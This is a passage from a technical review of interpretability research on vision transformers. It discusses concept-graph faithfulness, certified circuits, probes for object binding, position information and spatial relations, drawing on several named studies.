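These scores depend on what researchers substitute for the activity they remove. This is a bigger problem in a faithfulness test than in an ablation of one feature, because nearly everything outside the graph changes at once. Suppose a feature activates at 5 on 2% of images and at 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its median is 0. Chen and colleagues' mean ablation would leave a trace of this concept in every image, along with traces of thousands of others. The residual replacement researchers use the median, which avoids those traces but removes all the less common concepts, including ones that belong in the scene.

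Painted copies are a better answer, but a component in the middle of the network may receive some inputs from the picture with the zebra and others from the picture without it. That mixture might not occur with any single photograph.

Comparison with random graphs partly controls for the effect of the replacement values. A random graph of the same size puts the model into an equally unusual state, so a gap of more than 50 points is hard to attribute to those values alone. The exact percentages are less reliable. According to *Certified Circuits*, Miller and co-authors found in 2024 that common faithfulness measures are sensitive to choices in the evaluation. Scores from studies that use different replacement values and define the full model differently shouldn't be ranked against one another.

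### Several graphs for one behaviour

Even a perfect score would not show that a graph is the only correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examines this problem using the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameters. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the researchers' criteria.

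In their experiments, different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several algorithms matched the network's computation perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several parts of its activity equally well. The multiple interpretations of a single circuit may be the biggest difficulty for concept graphs, because two researchers could agree on every node and edge and still disagree about what the graph computes.

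Żukowska and colleagues found that the graphs they extracted from vision transformers depended partly on which images they sampled. They extracted 20 graphs for each class, each from a different sample of 128 images. Pooled over the classes, 34.5% of the edges formed a stable core that appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Repeated graphs agreed more closely as the samples grew from 8 images to 128.

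The graphs may vary because the model has several routes to the same answer, in which case each graph is a correct but partial account. Another possible reason is that a small difference early in the search can affect every later decision, so some of the edges may be there by accident. The improvement with larger samples suggests that the choice of images causes at least part of the variation.

Edges starting from attention heads were the least stable in both the supervised ViT and CLIP. Because attention connects the patches, these edges are also the most likely to show how a model relates the parts of an object or the positions of two animals.

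A graph can be useful even if it isn't unique. An edge that appears in nearly every run is a reasonable candidate for something the model regularly uses, and researchers can publish each edge's frequency with the graph.

### Guarantees of stability

*Certified Circuits* replaces this kind of informal check with a mathematical guarantee. The method makes 1,000 random subsets of a set of images of one class, deleting each image with a probability of 0.6, and extracts a circuit from each subset. A component stays in the final circuit if the method establishes with statistical confidence that more than 95% of circuits extracted this way would include it. It is certified as outside the circuit if more than 95% would exclude it. The method leaves the remaining components undecided and omits them from the circuit.

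The guarantee covers a number of changes to the image set, r, where each change adds, removes or replaces one image:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the threshold of 0.95 and p is the deletion probability. With p at 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the certified decisions hold for any single change, with 99.9% confidence. Protecting against five changes at the same threshold would require p to be about 0.89, which would leave roughly one image in nine for each run. Larger image sets make this practical, and the paper reports guarantees for up to 59 changes.

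Requiring stability also removed some misleading components. In the circuit for "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. Wrists appear in only some photographs of watches, so their influence on the circuit depends on the sample. The method does not protect against a cue that is nearly always present. If almost every photograph of a bus shows a road, a road component would be included in nearly every run and would be certified.

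The guarantee therefore covers how the circuit relates to the images, but not whether the circuit is faithful to the model. For vision models, it doesn't cover edges either, because the method certifies neurons or channels and then includes every connection between them. Hadad and co-authors (2026) do certify faithfulness for a fixed circuit under small changes to the input, but *Certified Circuits* notes that their approach is restricted to small models and simple image collections. No one has yet extended either guarantee to graphs of sparse features in a large vision transformer.

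### A faithful picture of a shortcut

Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. In the residual replacement graph for one such photograph, the last-layer feature for "freight car" has edges from three earlier features: "graffiti", "container" and "wheel". Chen and colleagues, using a different method, also found that a supervised vision transformer relies on graffiti for this class, and on bird feeders for hummingbirds. The agreement makes it likely that the graphs are right about the model. (The residual replacement researchers chose seven classes with known shortcuts, so they knew what to look for.)

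A fully faithful graph for "freight car" has to include graffiti if the model relies on it, even though graffiti has nothing to do with what makes something a freight car. Suppose the full model scores 9 for "freight car", the empty model scores 1, and graffiti supplies 3 of the 8 points between them. A graph with everything except graffiti would score 6, for a faithfulness of 5/8, or 0.625. Adding the graffiti node would raise the faithfulness to 1.

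The edge from "wheel" may likewise reflect only what is usually visible in pictures of freight cars. The residual replacement researchers read their graph as evidence that the model predicts "compositionally based on object parts", but graffiti isn't a part of a freight car. No faithfulness score can distinguish graffiti from wheels in this respect, because the score measures only how well the graph matches the model, not whether a feature is part of the real object. Distinguishing them requires testing the model on pictures of clean freight cars and of graffiti on ordinary walls.

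## Whether models represent individual objects

The third premise of the argument for concept graphs requires nodes and edges to vary with the objects in a picture, not only with which concepts are present. A faithful graph of a photograph with two freight cars could fail this requirement by having a single "freight car" node. A graph can meet it only if the model represents individual objects separately, for example by representing that one wheel belongs to the left car and another to the right car. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for such representations directly in the activations, without building a graph.

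### A probe for pairs of patches

Yihao Li and colleagues trained probes that receive the tokens of two patches, x and y, and output the probability that both patches belong to the same object. They call this property IsSameObject. The correct answers come from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. The probes differ in how they may combine the two tokens:

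| Probe | Formula | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(w·x + w·y + b) | One score for each patch, added together |
| Diagonal quadratic | σ(Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b) | Products within single dimensions |
| Full quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b) | Products of any two dimensions |
| Class-based | p·q | The chance that both patches get the same class |

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and p and q are the class probabilities that a linear classifier assigns to the two patches. Another version uses object identities instead of classes.

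Suppose one dimension of the tokens is 1 on the left car and −1 on the right car. The values of two patches sum to 2 if both are from the left car, −2 if both are from the right car, and 0 if one is from each. A linear probe always gives the mixed pair a probability between those of the other two pairs, so it can't separate mixed pairs from same-car pairs. A quadratic probe can use the product of the two values, which is 1 for both same-car pairs and −1 for the mixed pair, so it separates them easily.

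The quadratic probe beat the linear one in DINOv2-Large, so the result can't depend only on scoring each patch separately, for instance by how likely it is to lie in a large stretch of sky. Li and colleagues also take this as a sign that the model encodes the relation in quadratic form, like the comparison of queries and keys in attention. That is less certain, because a linear probe can't express "same" or "different" however the model encodes the objects.

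The full quadratic probe also beat the diagonal one, so the information is spread across combinations of dimensions. Its advantage over the class-based probe is the most relevant result for individual objects. If the tokens contained only class information, multiplying the class probabilities should work about as well, so the tokens must contain something more. That could be position or fine detail of appearance, which the class-based probe also discards, rather than object identity.

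### Accuracy and its baselines

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table compares the best layer of each large model with that baseline.

| Model | Accuracy | Points above baseline | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 17.6 | 64% |
| Supervised ViT | 84.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
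| CLIP | 82.9% | 10.3 | 38% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 3.7 | 14% |

A second baseline in the same study, which applies a single threshold to the distance between two patch embeddings, reached 77.2%, and MAE scored no higher. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn to bind objects from training objectives such as DINO's, not from the architecture alone.

However, the low score may be due more to the probe and the photographs than to MAE. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of quadratic probe on artificial images, each containing two identical blobs a few pixels apart. Because the blobs were identical, the probe could not use colour, texture or shape to tell them apart. A smaller MAE model reached 99.0%, slightly ahead of DINOv2 at 98.7%, while guessing gives 50.1%.

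Position helps even when a blob's outline is broken. When Tartaglini and Lepori rotated or shuffled each blob's patches, which broke the outline but kept the blob in roughly the same area, accuracy for MAE was still 87.3%. That is about 12 points lower than with the outline intact, but most of the performance above guessing remains. MAE evidently encodes enough information to group patches in simple scenes, even though a probe trained on cluttered photographs recovers little of it.

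### Identical red cars

Averaging a probe's results over many photographs can hide how it handles two objects of the same class. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of a different make and a red boat, and applied their trained probes to each layer of DINOv2-Large.

In the early layers, pairs of patches with similar surfaces scored high, even when one was on a car and the other on the boat's hull. In the middle layers, pairs on the same car scored high and pairs on different cars scored low. In the later layers, scores for pairs on different cars rose again, until the probe grouped all the red cars as one object. A simpler image with two identical cars and a boat gave the same pattern, and by the last layer many pairs of patches from different cars scored close to 1.

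The separation in the middle layers must depend on position. Li and colleagues prove that two identical patches with the same position embedding would have the same queries, keys and values, so attention would give them the same output. They suggest that the cars' representations merge later because the model discards precise position information in its last layers.

A handful of constructed images can't establish how often this happens in ordinary photographs. But the order in which the model distinguishes and then merges objects matters for concept graphs, which usually trace a prediction back from the final layers. If the representations of the two cars have merged by those layers, a late feature that is active on both may describe its layer correctly, while only earlier layers distinguish the cars.

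### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Li and colleagues compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. If the model uses the information, patches should attend more to patches of the same object. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers.

These correlations are weak. Squaring them shows that the scores account for 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. The correlations also come from the simplified image with two cars and a boat. Li and colleagues reasonably point out that attention has many functions besides binding. Nearby patches could also both attend to each other more and score higher on the probe, which would produce a correlation even if the model did not use object identity.

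Their ablation is stronger evidence. They used the probe's matrix W to extract a "binding" part from every token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, and shuffled these parts among the image's patches. Then they trained new linear classifiers to segment the image from the altered tokens, and separately measured the DINO training loss.

| Binding parts shuffled | Segmentation by class | Segmentation by individual | DINO loss |
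|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

Shuffling everything lowered performance by a fifth when segmenting individual objects and by about a ninth when segmenting classes. The larger drop for individual objects is expected if the extracted part mainly concerns individuals. But labelling each patch with a class doesn't require telling two cars apart, so the shuffle must have damaged other information too. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of each token would be a useful control, because some of the drop could come from putting unfamiliar vectors into the later layers.

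Li and colleagues also tried to improve the signal by replacing each patch's binding part with the average across the object the patch belongs to. The score for segmenting individual objects rose from 35.1 to 37.0. They used human outlines to identify the objects, so the result shows that a classifier can benefit from a cleaner signal, but not that the original model does.

The paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish a causal relationship between binding and performance on these tasks. It also assumes that the probe splits each token cleanly into a binding part and a feature part. The results make it plausible that the model uses information about which patches belong together, but they don't isolate that information.

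### Binding over distance

If a model represented a bus as one object, a probe should link its front wheel to its rear light as readily as two neighbouring windows. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested this with the same kind of probe and found that the probability falls with distance:

P(same | d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance, in patches, between two patches of the same object. The first term shrinks to 37% of its value each time d increases by λ, and c is the value the probability approaches at large distances. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, the average probability was 0.69 for the closest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5 patches, and c was about 0.43.

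On ADE20K, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of same-object patch pairs when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% when it covered 64 or more. Distance explains most of this difference. For pairs less than three patches apart, the average probability in DINOv3 was 0.74 regardless of object size.

Singal accepts that some decay is close to expected, since nearby patches have similar features. The more important claim is that distant patches keep a lasting bond, which the preprint infers from the probability levelling off at 0.43 instead of falling to zero. The floor should be compared with 0.5 instead, because the training set had equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe that had learned nothing would output about 0.5 for every pair. A floor of 0.43 could mean that the probe is uncertain at long range.

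Singal fitted the curve only to pairs from the same object, but interpreting its floor, c = 0.43, also requires the curve for pairs from different objects. If different-object pairs averaged 0.10 at a distance of 15 patches, the floor would be good evidence that the model still links distant parts of one object. It would be no evidence of this if they also averaged 0.43.

The fit is also uncertain in some layers. Over successive layers of DINOv2, the fitted floor falls from 0.53 to near zero while λ grows from 7 to almost 16 patches. Few objects in the photographs are large enough to contain pairs of patches much further apart than that, so the data can hardly distinguish between a slow decay and a quick decay to a floor.

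This is a single-author preprint, and its exact values need independent confirmation. The decay is better supported, since it appeared with three kinds of probe and on two image collections, and in a brief check of CLIP. A model could still represent a large object, such as a bus, by connecting the front wheel to the door and the door to the rear light, without linking the two ends directly. But if two buses stood bumper to bumper and the model didn't mark where one ended, the same chain could continue into the next bus.

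### Two individuals of one class

Singal also found that the probe failed more often to separate patches from neighbouring objects of the same class than patches from objects of different classes. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and matching the pairs on distance or object size barely changed it. A simple threshold on token similarity gave gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points, so similar appearance accounts for less than half of the probe's gap.

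This result is easier to interpret than the floor because it includes pairs from different objects. It fits the merging of the red cars, but the probe may be partly responsible. If most of the different-object pairs in its training set also differed in class, the probe could have learned to rely on class even where the tokens contained more specific information.

When Singal matched objects on size, partly hidden objects scored 0.3 points higher than fully visible ones in DINOv3 and 1.3 points lower in DINOv2. Before matching, the partly hidden objects scored 8 to 10 points higher, but they also tended to be larger and more central.

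In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) train no probe and compare only pairs of patches from the same category. They match the pairs on the distance and direction between patches, so one pair might come from a single zebra and the other from two zebras. They report the probability that a same-individual pair scores higher than a different-individual pair, so 0.5 is chance. Without the matching, distance alone reached 0.79 on COCO, which suggests how much of an ordinary probe's success could come from proximity.

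On the matched pairs, the similarity of two DINOv2 tokens scored 0.56, while the attention between them scored 0.80 in the head that did best on a separate set of images. Attention or another comparison of queries and keys also beat token similarity in the other seven models. The model computes queries and keys from the tokens, so the tokens must contain the distinction, but it takes up too little of each token to affect overall similarity much.

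Sabri and colleagues summarise where a patch i reads from by its attention address, the average position of the patches it attends to:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

A patch's address is the average position of the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. For example, a patch that divides its attention equally between columns 4 and 6 of the same row has an address in column 5. If all parts of a zebra have roughly the same address, the model gathers information for them from the same region, even when the parts look as different as a leg and a head.

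In photographs of several people, the addresses separated individuals with a score of 0.94 when the two patches showed different body parts, such as a head and a torso. Token similarity scored 0.65. Identical cut-outs of a zebra pasted on natural backgrounds each had their own address at layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2 and DINOv3. Moving one copy shifted its address by more than four patches and the other copy's by about one.

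The red-car probe could no longer make this kind of distinction near the top of the network. The models and images differ, but the contrast suggests that particular attention heads in late layers can distinguish identical objects even when a probe on whole tokens cannot. MAE shows the same contrast. It came last in Li and colleagues' comparison, and Singal's probe barely beat chance on it, but its best attention head was among the strongest in the matched test. These results are good reasons to attribute some negative findings to the method rather than the model.

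Intervening on the head gives more direct evidence of what the distinction does in the head. Sabri and colleagues took a patch on person A and replaced the part of its query that selects an image region with the same part from a patch on person B. The patch's share of attention on B minus its share on A rose from −0.50 to 0.22. An equally large change that left this part alone had almost no effect. Two later heads still attended more to A, so the edit controls where one head attends but doesn't reassign the patch to another person throughout the network. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the edit would affect the model's output.

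### Outlines, figure and ground

Where two objects meet, a model also has to represent which one the shared edge belongs to. Psychologists call this figure-ground organisation. People tend to see convex regions, which bulge outwards, as the object and the rest as background.

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) looked for this preference in BEiT, a model trained to predict hidden image patches as codes from a fixed visual vocabulary. They generated 10,000 images of a dart, a four-sided shape like an arrowhead with a notch in its base, and hid the notch. BEiT favoured filling the hidden area with the dart's colour, which produces a triangle, over the background colour, which preserves the dart.

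To see where this preference arises, they measured how much more the residual stream at each layer pointed towards one set of codes than the other. The difference stayed near zero until the last layer, then moved towards the triangle by amounts that varied widely between images. One attention head in the first layer added a small, consistent push towards the triangle. Reducing its output to 30% shifted the predictions towards the notched dart.

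The intervention shows that a single early head can affect how BEiT completes a shape, but it is less clear that the head represents convexity. The hidden notch borders the dart on two sides and the background on only one, so a rule that copied the most common neighbouring colour would also produce a triangle. Photographs in which convexity and local colour favour different completions would be a better test.

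Tartaglini and Lepori found heads that respond to another cue, the continuation of an outline from one patch to the next. Most of these heads are in the first four layers. Ablating the five strongest often reduced the binding probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones, although they call the ablation results "somewhat preliminary". Both studies identify computations that could help a model find an object's edges, but a model could use these cues locally without combining them into a representation of the whole object.

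### Colours attached to the wrong shapes

Chat models that accept pictures often make mistakes that suggest they fail to keep individual objects separate. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case in which a model had to describe one cell of a puzzle grid and reported "a triangle with an X inside", combining shapes from two neighbouring cells. Such errors could arise because the vision transformer never encodes which features belong to the same object, or because the rest of the system fails to use that information.

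Huang and colleagues measured what is available in DINOv2-Large. They generated images containing 18 coloured shapes, chosen from 64 combinations such as "red square" and "blue circle". If H(O) is the uncertainty about which combinations are present before seeing the activations Z, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty left afterwards, then

share of binding information = (H(O) − H(O|Z)) / H(O)

The initial uncertainty was 39.9 bits. A probe on the class token reduced it to 20.6 bits, a drop of about 48%, and a probe on all the patch tokens reduced it to 3.1 bits, a drop of 92%. The colours and shapes present somewhere in the image could be identified almost equally well from either source. Summarising the image in one vector therefore preserved information about which features were present but lost much of the information about how they combined.

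This measure is limited as evidence that models represent individual objects, because it counts kinds of object. Adding a second identical red square would not change the result. Huang and colleagues also warn that the model may not use the information their probes can decode.

Occlusion mattered in their experiments, unlike in Singal's. When the camera was lowered in computer-generated scenes so that objects overlapped more, the share of binding information not explained by separate features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. The two results are compatible, because the model may still represent the visible patches of a half-hidden cylinder as parts of one object even if the cylinder's shape has become harder to identify and to match with its colour.

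Other studies trace errors in chat models to later stages. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL search for a target, such as a green T, among distractors. The model attended mainly to distractors that shared one feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts. They attribute this to partial overlap between the model's representations of objects such as a green T and a red T. Training models to give the coordinates of each object in turn removed the binding errors in the study's tasks. Those models may already have had enough visual information but needed a procedure for handling objects one at a time.

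A related model, Qwen2-VL, does have a mechanism for connecting features to individual objects. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that the model first computes the position of the object it has to describe, then uses that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. Using images of four objects in a grid, they swapped the model's position signals for two objects and asked for the colour of one. Swapping the signals in the layers that retrieve features made the model retrieve the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. They trace binding errors to failures of this mechanism, which become more likely when several objects share features.

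CLIP often fails to distinguish scenes that contain the same concepts in different combinations. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) argues that CLIP's embeddings contain information about objects, but that the function CLIP learned for combining concepts is too complex to generalise well. A wrong answer about two objects is therefore poor evidence that the image encoder failed to separate them. Models trained from scratch on enough artificial scenes with several objects learned a simpler function that worked for unseen objects.

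### One node for two cars

There is fairly good evidence that vision transformers contain information about individual objects, especially in middle layers and in some attention heads. Concept graphs don't show this information, because they have a node for "car" but no separate nodes for individual cars.

Part of the reason is that the published methods sum or average a feature's activations over tokens, which can produce the same node for pictures with different numbers of objects. Suppose a "car" feature has an activation of 2 on every patch of a car. One large car covering 40 patches gives a total of 80, and so do two small cars covering 20 patches each.

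Keeping the tokens separate would help, but it wouldn't be enough to show which patches belong to the same object, because that is a relation between tokens and each sparse feature describes only one. "Wheel" and "car" features can be active on the right patches without any feature connecting this wheel with this car. An edge between features on different patches could represent the connection, but it would run through attention, which the published graphs either omit or don't trace from patch to patch.

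The third premise fails for objects in the graphs published so far, even though the models often contain the information it requires. Leaving out individual objects may not be a flaw, however, in a graph that explains only the label "car".

Researchers could try to recover individual objects by grouping patches before they build the concept graph. Sabri and colleagues grouped patches by the region that each query selects, and this separated repeated objects much better than grouping by the final tokens. It scored 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the final tokens, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human outlines. A concept graph could then have one "wheel" node and one "car" node for each group.

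Researchers would need to test the new edges separately, for example by ablating "wheel" only on the left car's patches and measuring "car" on both cars. If "car" fell more on the left car, that would support separate nodes for the two cars. If it fell equally on both, the two nodes would impose a distinction that is absent from this part of the model's computation.

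## Position and spatial relations

The third premise also requires a concept graph to vary with where things are in the image. At least one circuit from before vision transformers did this, so the requirement is not unreasonable, but it is much harder to meet in a graph that sums a feature's activity over the whole image.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) traced how the convolutional network InceptionV1 detects cars. One car-detecting neuron gets its main inputs from neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a five-by-five grid of weights, with one weight for each place the part could occupy relative to the car. The weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and the weights for wheels are the reverse. Wheels therefore increase the neuron's activity when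 they are below the car's centre and reduce it when they are where the roof should be.

Researchers can read the arrangement from these weights, and the network computes with the same weights, so the circuit shows spatial structure that the model uses. The network presumably learned the arrangement from photographs in which cars are nearly always upright, but it learned more than that wheels and windows appear together.

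Replacing each grid with the sum of its weights could hide a connection. If the weights for windows were +1 in ten cells at the top, −1 in ten cells at the bottom and 0 in between, they would sum to zero, and the connection from windows to cars would disappear from the diagram. Concept graphs for vision transformers make a similar simplification when they combine a feature's activity across patches. Researchers also have no fixed grid of weights to use instead, because attention recalculates for every image how strongly one patch affects another.

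### What averaging over patches removes

Let aᵢ(f) be the activity of feature f on patch i. In a graph that sums over patches, the value of the node for f is

n(f) = a₁(f) + a₂(f) + … + a_N(f)

Averaging only divides this by N. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the node keeps its value if the same activities move to different patches. Take a picture only four patches wide:

| Feature and picture | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Sum |
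|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", cat on the left | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "dog", cat on the left | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| "cat", cat on the right | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| "dog", cat on the right | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both pictures give a "cat" node of 5 and a "dog" node of 5. The same argument applies to each feature separately, so moving the "wheel" activity to a position above the "window" activity would also leave the "wheel" and "window" nodes unchanged.

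The argument holds only if rearranging the picture just moves activities between patches. In a real vision transformer, a token also carries information about its own position and about other patches, so a feature may respond differently after the move. For the sums to reveal which animal is where, a single feature has to combine position with content before the summing. A feature active only on cats in the left half of the frame, for example, would have a sum of 5 for the first picture and 0 for the second, whereas a feature active on the leftmost patches whatever they show would have the same sum for both.

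The edges could differ as well. In a single-image graph, they are calculated from gradients that pass through attention, which can depend on position. (Without position information, the model would treat the patches as an unordered set, and swapping them would change neither nodes nor edges.) The edge from "cat" to a later feature might be 1.2 when the cat is on the left and 0.9 when it is on the right. But someone who saw only the 1.2 could not tell where the cat was.

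Researchers could keep some of the lost information by giving each node the average position of its activity:

c(f) = Σ i · aᵢ(f) / Σ aᵢ(f)

This measure puts "cat" at 1.6 and "dog" at 3.2 in the first picture, and at 3.6 and 1.2 in the second. It fails when a picture contains two cats, because their average position could fall on the empty floor between them.

### Position detectors and the left side of an object

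Some sparse features respond to position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* identifies them from each feature's average activity at every patch. In early layers, some features are active on one row, one column or a single patch. In deeper layers the patterns are more diffuse, probably because attention mixes information from different places. Together, these position features cover the whole grid, and the paper concludes that the model keeps a complete representation of position throughout the network.

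Coverage is weaker evidence than precision, since a single feature active everywhere would also cover the grid. The sharp detectors make it plausible that the early layers represent precise positions. For the later layers, researchers would need to measure how accurately the diffuse detectors, taken together, can locate a patch. These features are evidence that position can be decoded, because each one is a simple readout of the activations.

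The same study also built a graph with a position feature as its target. The feature, L3#509 (number 509 in layer 3), is active on the left side of objects. Two sharp position detectors in layer 0 lead to a broader one in layer 1, which helps activate L3#509 along with other features and the error term. A concept graph can therefore show spatial information even after averaging over tokens. The edges are some evidence that the network uses its position detectors to compute L3#509, but they are estimated from gradients. The graph also doesn't establish that any label depends on L3#509.

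The name "left side of an object" needs the same scrutiny as "jumping". The feature could instead be a position detector, which responds to a place in the frame. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so the left side of an object is usually in the left half of the picture, and a feature for "something object-like in the left half of the frame" could have the same top images. To tell the two apart, researchers could move a dog to the far right of a picture and check whether the feature is still active on the left side of the dog.

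Even if L3#509 is named correctly, it would be active on the left side of each animal in both pictures, so its total activation would hardly change when the cat and dog swapped places. The third premise is therefore only partly true for space. Published graphs can contain features for positions and sides, but they have no node or edge that represents "the cat is to the left of the dog".

### Position from layer to layer

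The models may still contain this information even though the graphs omit it. In the appendix to their study of object binding, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each patch's horizontal and vertical position from its token in DINOv2-Large. The error rose markedly at layer 21 of 24. They give this as the reason the identical red cars merge in the later layers.

The timing fits this explanation only loosely. In a test image with two identical cars, the same-object scores for patches on different cars clustered near zero before layer 12 and then rose gradually. Position error increased sharply only well after that rise began, so fading position information can't easily explain the start of the rise. A higher error also means only that a linear probe has more difficulty reading position. Sabri and colleagues found attention heads near the top of DINOv2 that could still tell identical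 zebras apart.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi et al., 2025) provides evidence that the arrangement of parts affects a model's answers. It uses object anagrams, which are pairs of images with the same local textures but different arrangements of parts, so that each image shows a different kind of object. Its Configural Shape Score measures how well a model recognises both images in a pair. Among 86 models, DINOv2 and two models trained with text, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP, scored near the top. BagNet, which sees only small pieces of the image, scored at chance.

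A model that recognises both images must use the arrangement of their parts, because the parts hardly differ. A graph that sums over patches might have the same early nodes for both images but different class nodes at the end. The arrangement would first appear as a difference in some later feature, and the graph wouldn't show where that difference came from.

*Local to Contextually-Local Representations* (2025) separates each patch's representation into content and position to study how DINOv2 gets from local patches to a whole shape. In models that recognise whole shapes well, content stays tied to its location through many layers while the position part becomes more refined, and attention heads gradually shift from nearby patches to distant ones. In weaker models, content loses its tie to location early.

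In this comparison, decodable position information correlated with better shape recognition, but other differences between the models could explain both. The paper's results on register tokens are closer to a causal test. Registers are extra tokens that don't represent any part of the image. Without them, some models store information about the whole image in patches with little content, such as plain background, and those patches lose their local information. Models with registers preserved local information better and recognised whole shapes better. Registers may also help in other ways, so position information may not explain all of the improvement.

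### Judging whether two objects are the same

Representing a relation between two objects requires some comparison between them, so representing their positions is not enough. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for such a comparison inside vision transformers. They further trained pretrained models on 6,400 images, each containing two small shapes, to judge whether the shapes matched in both form and colour. CLIP and DINOv2 models got more than 99% of new images right. In a harder task, the models judged whether two pairs of shapes had the same relation, so two mismatched pairs also counted as "same". Both models reached 98% accuracy.

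In CLIP, attention in the first half of the network stayed mostly within each object, and attention between the two objects peaked around layer 6. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages. On the harder task, attention between the members of a pair peaked at layer 5, and attention between the pairs peaked later.

Attention patterns can't establish what the model computes, so the researchers also intervened on its activations. For the perceptual stage, they searched for one set of directions that encoded an object's colour and another that encoded its shape. In an image of a red square and a blue square, for example, they replaced the colour part of the blue square's tokens with the colour part from a red object in another image. If the model then answered "same", it had used that part to compare the colours. The swaps succeeded in the early layers, but their success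 rate fell to chance or below from layer 5 onwards.

They next gave both objects representations of colour or shape that came from no real object. The comparison worked well on sums of two real representations and less well on blends of two, but failed on random vectors. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of matching objects.

The harder task is an unusually clear example of information that stays decodable after the model stops using it. From layer 5 to the end of the network, a linear probe could decode from a pair's tokens whether its members matched. At layer 5, adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair reliably changed the model's judgement of that pair. In deeper layers, the same intervention mostly failed, although the probe's accuracy stayed high. By then the model had probably moved the judgement to other tokens and no longer used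 the copy the probe read.

The ability didn't always carry over to new kinds of images. Lepori and colleagues tested the models, without more training, on realistic computer-generated pictures of two objects on a table. CLIP got 93.9% right. DINOv2 had done slightly better than CLIP on the simple shapes, but it got 48.0% on these pictures, no better than guessing. Its attention still went through similar stages on the realistic pictures, so examining attention alone would not have revealed the failure.

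Models without pretraining performed poorly even on simple shapes. On the harder task they stayed at chance until the researchers added two training objectives, one that kept colour and shape in separate parts of each token and one that encouraged the two stages of attention. With both, accuracy rose to 94.1%, but only to 77.4% on combinations of colour and shape absent from training. A model can therefore fail at either stage.

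These interventions are good evidence that a vision transformer can learn to use a relation between objects, but they don't show that pretrained models compare objects this way without the extra training. "Same" is also an easier relation than "left of" in one respect. Swapping two objects never changes whether they match, so the model doesn't have to represent which object is in which place.

### Distance and three-dimensional layout

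"In front of" and "behind" depend on distance from the camera, which a flat image doesn't contain directly. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), El Banani and co-authors trained readouts on frozen models to predict the depth and orientation of each visible surface. DINOv2 did well and CLIP poorly. They also matched points between two photographs of the same object or scene from different angles, using only the similarity of the models' features. The matches became much worse as the difference in angle grew. The features evidently contain information about the surfaces visible from one viewpoint, but not a stable description of the object in three dimensions.

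A depth probe can partly succeed by learning how scenes are usually laid out. In street photographs, the road at the bottom is close and the sky at the top is far away, so a patch's height in the frame and a rough idea of its content predict much of its depth. A useful control would give the probe only those two facts, or test it on pictures taken from unusual angles.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al., 2025) analyses DINOv2 with a sparse dictionary of 32,000 features and identifies which of them matter most to a linear readout of depth. It finds three groups among them that resemble cues in human vision: perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. This makes it less likely that the readout depends only on height in the frame. Because the researchers trained the readout, the result shows that depth cues are decodable and which features carry them, but not whether DINOv2 itself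 combines those features into an estimate of distance. It also does not show how the model computes one feature from another.

### Where chat models locate objects

Chat models that accept images are better for testing whether a model uses position information, because people can ask them where things are. In these models, a vision transformer turns the image into tokens, and an adapter passes them to a language model. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and one of InternVL-3.5 for the coordinates of a box around an object.

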